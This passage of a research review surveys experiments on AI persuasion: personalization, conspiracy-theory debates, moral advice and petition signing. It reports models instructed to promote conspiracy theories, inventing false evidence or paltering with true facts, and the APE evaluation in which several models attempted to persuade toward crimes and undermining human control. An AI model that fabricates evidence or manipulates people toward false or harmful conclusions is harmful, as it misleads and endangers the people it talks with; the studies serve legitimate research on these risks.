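Participants also had to argue for a side. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, they tended to end up closer to the side they had defended, so their opponents had to overcome the effect of the participants' own arguments. Human opponents who received data had to read and use it within the debate's time limit, which may be why the data didn't help them.

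### Three methods in the levers study

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization with far more people and with longer conversations. They supplied the information in three ways:

1. In the prompt, the model received the listener's initial rating of the issue and her written explanation of it.
2. In fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, about half of the examples included the rating, the explanation and nine more facts. These ranged from age, education and party to political knowledge, trust in AI and how important the listener found the issue.
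3. In the reward model, the same information helped to predict which candidate reply would move this particular listener most. The researchers randomly supplied or withheld it during the conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported that, across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points without it. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it is only about 5 percent of the 8.5-point effect. Asking the model for facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalization did.

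Some of the information may have been redundant, because a listener who has just written down her reasons is likely to mention them when a chatbot challenges her view, and a chatbot without the file can answer them then. The 0.43 points may therefore be a fair estimate of how much it helps a persuader to know what the listener thinks a few minutes earlier, but understate the full benefit of knowing it.

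### Earlier studies of microtargeting

Interest in tailored persuasion grew after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues as the most extensive evaluation up to that time. It found that targeting by demographic and political traits significantly outperformed other strategies, but only on some issues.

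Two projects then tested messages that matched the recipient's psychology. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages influenced people more than generic ones did, including in marketing for consumer products. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. They warned of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's personalities from what they read, then automatically write advertisements to match.

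Hackenburg and Margetts got a different result when they tailored messages to demographic and political traits. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four US policy issues during the survey. Some participants received a message tailored to their own traits, some received one tailored to different traits, and others received the best message GPT-4 could write without information about the reader.

| Issue | Correct traits | Wrong traits | No traits |
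|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 pp | 8.0 pp | 6.4 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 pp | 4.2 pp | 11.9 pp |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 pp | 1.0 pp | 8.4 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 pp | 0.1 pp | 1.1 pp |
| Weighted average | 4.8 pp | 3.1 pp | 6.2 pp |

Correctly targeted messages were less persuasive on average than the generic message, although chance could explain the difference. Each additional trait added 0.13 points, which could also be chance, and messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

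The researchers offered three explanations. The best case for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have correctly identified the most common opinion in each group but written as though everyone in the group held it, which would put off people who didn't fit the stereotype.

Matz and her colleague Jacob Teeny replied that demographic facts were the wrong data and that detailed psychological profiles would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain this data. They agreed that their result did not rule out an advantage from tailoring with other models or better data.

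### Newer trials and reviews

Trials since then have not settled the disagreement. To test tailoring to groups, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of US political parties in an experiment with 4,955 people (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 2025). These messages were about as persuasive as those GPT-4 wrote without playing a partisan. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two trials with about 650 people each. Personalized appeals did better than generic ones in the second trial but not in the first, and appeals with false personalization did worst.

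Personality matching has had mixed results too. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched political advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. But Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) ran three experiments with 618 people and found that matching had limited and inconsistent effects unless they controlled which features of a product or action the messages described. Without that control, a message for an adventurous person may work better because it mentions a more attractive feature, which might appeal to cautious people as well.

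Reviews that combine many studies report results more favorable to tailoring, but they mostly address other questions. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalized advertisements generally worked better than generic ones. The experiments covered advertising in general, and people may hold political opinions more firmly than product preferences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered seven studies with 17,422 participants, but it compared AI with human persuaders, and only one of the studies explicitly used personalization.

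### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. On support for NATO, messages tailored to the recipient's actual traits were 4.7 points more persuasive than messages tailored to the wrong traits, but 2.8 points less persuasive than the generic message. A study that made only the first comparison would have found a large benefit from tailoring. A campaign should care about the second, because it can always send everyone its best generic message.

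The outcome a study measures also matters, because people may find a message appealing, or trust the chatbot that sent it, without changing their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts noted that several of the studies Teeny and Matz relied on did not directly measure attitude change in a randomized experiment. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to hidden signals from the listener's body, cites experiments in which emotional language and a chatbot's apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

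Small studies also cannot detect small gains. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people in each of their two GPT-4 groups. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.7 points either side of the estimate. Distinguishing a gain of 0.43 points from zero would take about 26,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers adjust for people's initial ratings, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. If journals prefer statistically significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

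The levers study and the GPT-4 debates are compatible, although their headline numbers are very different. With the same standard deviation, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to about 3 percent higher odds, which is within the interval for GPT-4 with data versus without it. The levers study gives the better estimate for current chatbots that receive a short profile, because it was much larger and compared the same kind of persuader with and without the data.

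### Long histories and millions of outcomes

A short profile contains much less than a company might know about a person. Someone who has used an assistant for months may have told it about her health, marriage, money worries and the arguments that changed her mind before. None of these experiments gave the persuader such a detailed record.

Researchers have begun to build the parts of a system that tailors arguments to the listener. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search a person's past activity for relevant records and another to summarize them in a profile. They used the profile to predict which messages would persuade that person, which is easier than actually persuading them. The most useful profile depended on the context, which suggests that a fixed list of traits leaves out much of what matters.

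*MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that talks with customers about vehicles and remembers earlier conversations. It records what was said, how trusting and receptive the customer seemed, which strategies worked, and what concessions came up in the negotiation. The method is defined for personas (descriptions of customers), so success with them would not show that the agent persuades real people over several months.

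Kokotajlo also imagined a tool that had learned from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. The reward model in the levers study was trained on 56,283 conversations, about half of them with personal data. If each of the nine extra facts had only two possible values, there would be 512 types of listener and about 55 conversations with personal data for each type. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average opinion change for one type would be uncertain by about 6.6 points either way. Ten million conversations with personal data would reduce that to about 0.35 points.

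This makes the levers study weak evidence against Kokotajlo's idea, although a reward model can also learn about each type from similar ones. But if nearly everyone responds best to the same arguments, a company with ten million conversations would mainly become more certain of that. It would also need to measure whether users were actually persuaded. Jones and Bergen mention clicks, users' sentiment and agreement during the conversation as possible feedback, but a user can agree with a chatbot just to end the discussion.

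An everyday assistant would have both its users' trust and their data, so an experiment would have to separate the effects of the two. Researchers could ask long-term users for permission to use their chat histories, then have an unfamiliar chatbot argue with all of them, giving it the histories of a randomly chosen half. Any difference in how much the two halves were persuaded would come from the data. Repeating the experiment with the familiar assistant would show how much trust adds.

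## Experiments on arguing for false and harmful conclusions

Wei Dai feared tools that could argue for any conclusion, so it matters whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. Conspiracy theories are a better test of this than political opinions, which researchers usually can't mark as right or wrong. Most conspiracy theories are false, and many people half believe one. In experiments, AI has raised belief in them about as much as it has lowered it. The truth has had an advantage in what people say they would post afterwards, and when the model's instructions or training favor accuracy.

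### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first large project used AI only to argue against the theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo:

1. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that made it convincing, then rated their belief from 0 to 100.
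2. The model received this description and tried to talk the participant out of the theory over three rounds of messages. A control group discussed an unrelated topic.
3. Everyone rated their belief again. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers repeated the question after ten days and after two months.

Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20 percent of its starting level, so someone who started at 80 would typically drop to 64. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of the researchers' magazine article, reports that the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average and that about a quarter of participants no longer believed the theory afterwards. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and the rest misleading.

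The researchers found the same level of doubt two months later, whereas more than half of the opinion change in the levers study had disappeared after one month. The effect of rebutting a factual claim may last longer because people seldom see new evidence for the other side, while arguments about policy continue in the news. But nobody has compared the two kinds of belief in a single experiment.

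Most participants still believed their conspiracy theory after the conversation. The psychologist Robbie Sutton said in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs which had drawn people to such beliefs were still there.

In June 2026 the journal Science, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026,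 the fall is still about 20 percent, and the main analyses include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported.

Other experiments support the basic finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended it to theories about Jews. The effect seems to come mostly from facts and evidence. *Just the facts* (2025), by the same team, varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that it also persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

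### Arguing for and against the same theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can talk people into conspiracy theories as effectively as it can talk them out of them. They ran four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants who rated their belief between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

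The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model and instructions | People | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
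| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as effective at arguing for the theory as against it, and chance could explain the small differences. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o attempted to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

These results count against a strong version of Mercier's claim that people are hard to fool. If a chatbot can move listeners equally far toward true and false conclusions, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so being persuaded is little evidence that a conclusion is true. People did much better in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where they followed good advice far more often than bad. That may be because they knew something about the answers, whereas Costello and colleagues deliberately chose undecided people. Someone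 who firmly rejects a theory might be much harder to convince.

The researchers included no control group, which weakens the comparison. They relied instead on earlier experiments in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. Any drift that affected both groups equally would leave the gap of about 26 points between them in the first experiment unchanged, but it would change how much of that gap came from each side's arguments. If everyone would have drifted up by 2 points anyway, arguing for the theories added only 11.6 points and arguing against them removed 14.1. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest advantage for truth.

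Large changes in belief were also more common when the model argued against the theory, which the averages don't show. In that case, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that misleading conversations convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while truthful ones led a smaller number to abandon it more fully.

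That may be a real advantage for truth, and the researchers found it again in their fourth experiment. But the scale could explain part of it. People started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. For example, someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by that much.

People also liked the misleading chatbot better in several respects. In the first experiment they rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with any inclination they already had toward the theory. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading ones. A company that used a chatbot this way might therefore see no drop in customer ratings to warn it of a problem.

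### Corrections

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had talked with the misleading chatbot that it might have given them false information. A second model then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49 percent to 99 percent after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

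In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also got a correction, and the effect of that case remained. Corrections therefore seem to undo persuasion toward falsehoods without undoing persuasion toward the truth.

The correction came within minutes from a model that had the full transcript, along with an admission that the first chatbot might have lied. Real victims of a persuasion tool are unlikely to get such help. Because every participant was corrected before leaving, the experiment cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The two-month result from 2024 applies only to arguments against conspiracy theories.

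### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They did not preregister this experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory. Arguing for the theories became much less effective, while arguing against them worked about as well as before.

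The instruction lowered the persuasive effect in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85 percent, the model argued for the theory but less persuasively. Those conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points, since 0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 is roughly the overall average of 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model's failure to comply. By this rough calculation, though, the weaker arguments matter at least as much, because they alone lower the effect from about 12 points to 7.8.

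A gain of 7.8 points is still substantial for a model that makes few false claims. Even without the instruction, most of what the model said in support of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It is a form of filtered evidence, like the seven true facts about closing the main street.

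Another limit of the accuracy instruction is that someone who wants to mislead people will leave it out. To protect the public, developers would have to build something similar into the model.

### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, with their ordinary safeguards. The prompt again allowed them to invent evidence, and 1,272 people took part. The results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory were:

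| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When arguing against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini had a larger effect when arguing against the theories than when arguing for them, while Claude and Grok had a somewhat larger effect when arguing for them. These effects were larger than GPT-4o's, possibly because the newer models wrote about twice as much. When arguing for the theories, Gemini made the most false claims and had the smallest effect of the three models that usually complied. This fits the levers study's finding that lying doesn't make a model more persuasive, though three models are too few to establish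 a pattern.

GPT-5.2 openly declined in about 16 percent of conversations and argued against the theory in another 62 percent. Costello and colleagues write that it "almost entirely refused", but it tried to promote the theory in about one conversation in five. Its results still show that a developer can release a capable model that usually won't mislead people in this way, though the other three results show that this behavior is not automatic.

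Before and after the conversation, participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary public post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After a conversation for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok or Gemini, and chance could explain each of those increases. With GPT-5.2, that proportion fell by 20.8 points.

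In conversations where the model complied, arguing against a theory changed people's posts about three times as much as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs that chatbots create may spread from person to person more slowly than true ones, which would weaken the compounding growth in Kokotajlo's argument. But the posts were hypothetical, and people posting anonymously have less reputation to lose. A belief can also affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated, even if they never post about it.

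Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Education made a small difference. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably related to how much people changed their views, so there is little evidence in the data that only one political camp is vulnerable.

### Theories about events still unfolding

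A model arguing about the Moon landing can draw on decades of published rebuttals, but it has far less material in the days after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested AI in this situation, after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The study appeared in the journal PNAS, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

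Within days of the Trump shooting, and again within days of Kirk's death, people who held a conspiratorial view of the event either talked with a chatbot that argued against that view, read a list of 15 known facts, or chatted about something unrelated. The first experiment had 472 participants and the second had 1,042. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking with the chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 points in the second. Reading the list lowered it by only about 1 point in each.

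The model argued differently when little was known about an event. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it devoted less of its writing to facts and logic than in conversations about classic theories. It devoted more to urging caution while information was incomplete, asking people what would support their suspicions, and directing them to credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more was known, its approach was closer to the usual one.

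A truthful persuader can therefore weaken belief in a theory without proof that it is false, by pointing out that nobody has shown it to be true. But the chatbot was less successful at getting people to believe the official account. It did not clearly raise trust in that account after the Trump shooting, and raised it by 5.1 points after Kirk's death. The researchers did not test a chatbot that argued for the new theories. Such a chatbot might do especially well in the first days after an event, when fact-checkers have little to check its made-up claims against.

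It is unclear whether these conversations make people more resistant to the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first shooting, police caught a second gunman on Trump's property. The odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among people who had talked with the chatbot as among the others. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such difference in beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower among people who had talked with the chatbot.

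### Whether listeners notice false claims

People could resist misleading AI by noticing when it says something false, but they seem to be very bad at this. In the expert study, listeners' sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the total number of claims explained 89 percent. If listeners had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have explained more than the total did.

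A general warning may not help much. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, chatbots argued for or against false theories. The consent form said that the information might be inaccurate, yet people rated the chatbot that argued for the theories as no more biased than the one that argued against them. A made-up statistic looks just like a real one, and people can't easily look up a dozen claims during a conversation.

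On average, then, people don't inherently resist an AI that misleads them more than one that informs them. Truth keeps some advantages, but most come from a model that won't argue for the theory, a later correction, or the listener's reluctance to repeat a claim in public, rather than from the listener catching a lie. The main sign that listeners themselves respond to better evidence is that more of the large changes were toward the truth than away from it. Each of these advantages can fail. For example, an operator can choose a model that complies, and someone who talks privately with a trusted assistant may never hear a correction.

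### Whether models agree to argue for harmful conclusions

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade people to join a terrorist group. They can test whether it tries. Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) for this purpose, with colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and elsewhere. It uses three language models:

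- the persuader, which is the model under test and has instructions to argue for a given statement
- a simulated persuadee, which starts with an opinion and replies to the arguments
- an evaluator, which reads the persuader's messages and judges whether they attempt to persuade.

The 600 statements range from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to conspiracy theories and calls for serious crimes, such as abducting people for ransom. The evaluator's judgments matched those of human coders 84 percent of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other.

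*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) summarized the first results, which showed that models that always refused to help with a crime when asked directly would often try to persuade another person to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in around 30 percent of cases on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o refused in 10 to 40 percent of these cases, but almost never did so after the researchers weakened its safeguards with further training.

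The researchers reported these results to the developers, and several newer models then made far fewer attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But the improvement was uneven. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported attempt rates near zero on the most harmful topics for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt in about 90 percent of cases when set to reason briefly before answering, and in about 25 percent when set to reason at length. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 35 percent.

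Google's safety report also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but Google saw no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues replied that the test was too small to tell, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled but the uncertainty was very large.

A model that refuses to promote terrorism may still promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or statements about undermining human control. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to argue for conspiracy theories to real people. Developers may find it easier to write a refusal rule for abduction than for disputed claims, some of which could turn out to be true.

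APE cannot show how many people such arguments would persuade. Participants in the conspiracy experiments were undecided, whereas most people firmly reject kidnapping, so the opinion shifts in those experiments are weak evidence of how persuasive arguments for crimes would be. Kowal and colleagues argue that attempts matter anyway, because even a very low success rate could do serious harm if a chatbot reached enough people. One model's refusals also give limited protection while others comply, since a user who wants to argue for a harmful conclusion can switch models.

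## Experiments on moral judgments and actions

Wei Dai feared that persuasion tools would hijack people's values, but most experiments have measured opinions about policies, candidates or conspiracy theories. An opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same. For example, a resident who opposes closing her town's main street to cars because she cares about its shops may support the closure after learning that it would bring them more customers.

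A persuader might change any of four things:

| | What it is | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | An answer to a particular question | "The main street should close to cars" | Ratings in many large experiments |
| Moral judgment | A verdict on one case | "The council was wrong to break its promise to the shopkeepers" | Ratings in several smaller experiments |
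| Value | Something a person cares about across many cases and over a long time | Keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good | Only rough substitutes, such as patterns in moral judgments |
| Action | Something a person does | Signing a petition against the closure | Petitions, small donations and the choice of a book |

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Early research on AI moral advice used rare emergencies. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave people a language model's advice on the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save several others. People's judgments moved toward the advice. Dolan (2025) reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models tend to recommend inaction and to answer "no" more often than "yes", so their advice can depend on how someone words the question.

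*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but they still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people might ask a chatbot about. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the altruistic one. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale with one option at each end.

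In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas with advice. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a doctorate made no clear difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether a bad track record would make an adviser less persuasive. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing AdviceAI's recommendation. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless advice. It advised one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plant.

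People rated the useless version of AdviceAI at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the useful one at +38. But selfish advice on the dilemma then moved their answers by about 18 points whichever version they had used. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, Claude lost influence as people discovered it was unreliable. AdviceAI's recommendation on the dilemma looked sensible, which may have led people to overlook its earlier answers.

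In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice without reasons recommended the selfish option and then restated the dilemma. The absurd reasons included the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points toward selfishness, while the absurd advice moved them 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of advice with good reasons and advice with none. They concluded that people mostly defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues independently found a similar result in 2026 using a single dilemma about sacrificing someone.

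Good reasons may still have helped. If the two groups were the same size, the published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved answers by about 9.9 points, 3 points more than advice without them. A rough 95 percent interval for that gap runs from −1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with good reasons adding nothing or doubling the advice's effect.

Even so, reasons seem to matter less here than facts do in policy arguments. People already know why they should keep a promise and why they might want an extra $100, so a chatbot has little to teach them about the laptop. If people defer to recommendations on moral questions, a persuader may only need to control an assistant that people routinely ask for advice, without having the most convincing arguments that Wei Dai imagined. Landes and colleagues measured judgments only within one session, however, so their results do not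 show that anyone's values changed.

### Moral inclinations two weeks later

Two experiments in 2026 came closer to measuring people's values by questioning them again about two weeks after they talked with a chatbot. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person (a deontological approach), and the other for whatever would produce the best overall outcome (a utilitarian approach).

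The researchers measured both inclinations with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm would achieve enough good that the two approaches disagree. In the other ten, it would not, so both approaches reject it. Let *i* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first ten and *c* the share she rejects in the second ten. The standard method then calculates

*U* = *c* − *i*  and  *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

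where *U* is her utilitarian inclination and *D* her deontological one. Someone who rejects nine harmful acts when they aren't worth it and six when they are has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades her to reject two more of the worthwhile ones, *U* falls to 0.1 and *D* rises to about 0.89.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, each in the direction their chatbot had argued for. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, roughly 60 and 75 percent as large.

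Lyu and colleagues interpret this as "deep internalization", but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who remembered deciding with the chatbot that an act was wrong could repeat that verdict without having changed how she thinks about other cases. Testing people on new dilemmas would help separate the two explanations.

A second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, tested for effects on questions the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues reported that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which made them say they were less likely to vote for each of the policies. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot, possibly because people who care about outcomes disagree about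 what a policy's outcomes would be.

These are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the inclination by the difference in policy support between people with stronger and weaker inclinations. Random assignment supports a causal reading only of the chatbot's effect on the inclination. A religious upbringing, for example, might make someone both more committed to moral rules and more opposed to euthanasia. In that case, a chatbot could strengthen her commitment to rules without changing her view of euthanasia. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment did not show a lasting carry-over.

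Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, made a stronger claim from a smaller sample. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the events with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they talked with a second chatbot about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven of them rated all eight events again about two weeks later.

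The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an event above 5 on the 9-point scale, and for strictness when the rating was below 5. Ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after it argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after it argued for strictness, which it did with 26 people, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of events that people had not discussed barely changed.

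This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more typical one. Someone who would usually rate an event 6 may happen to give it an 8, and her next rating will probably be lower whatever she hears in between. The chatbot always argued for a change in the same direction that chance alone would tend to produce. The control condition averaged high and low ratings together, so these changes could have canceled out there. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation for their results.

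Even if the whole effect is real, it seems narrow. The chatbot had a limited and inconsistent influence on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, even though this question was about the same event. A lasting change in someone's values should affect more than one rating of a case they have already discussed.

An assistant can influence someone a little every day, but both two-week experiments followed a single session of persuasion and did not test whether weeks of small influences would add up to a change in values. This influence can occur during ordinary tasks, such as writing, when people haven't asked for advice. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even when users knew about the bias in advance.

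### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside were concerned about changes in attitudes because attitudes are linked to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested how well changes in people's ratings predict changes in their actions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

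An AI model tried to persuade each participant to sign a petition without revealing this aim. Participants could then open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. A control group talked with AI about a neutral topic.

Conversations with the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organization 8 pence more of a bonus payment. These effects match or exceed many that researchers have found for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though those earlier experiments varied widely.

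In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts and found that the ones that changed people's ratings most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. The prompt that told the model to give facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, less than any other. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

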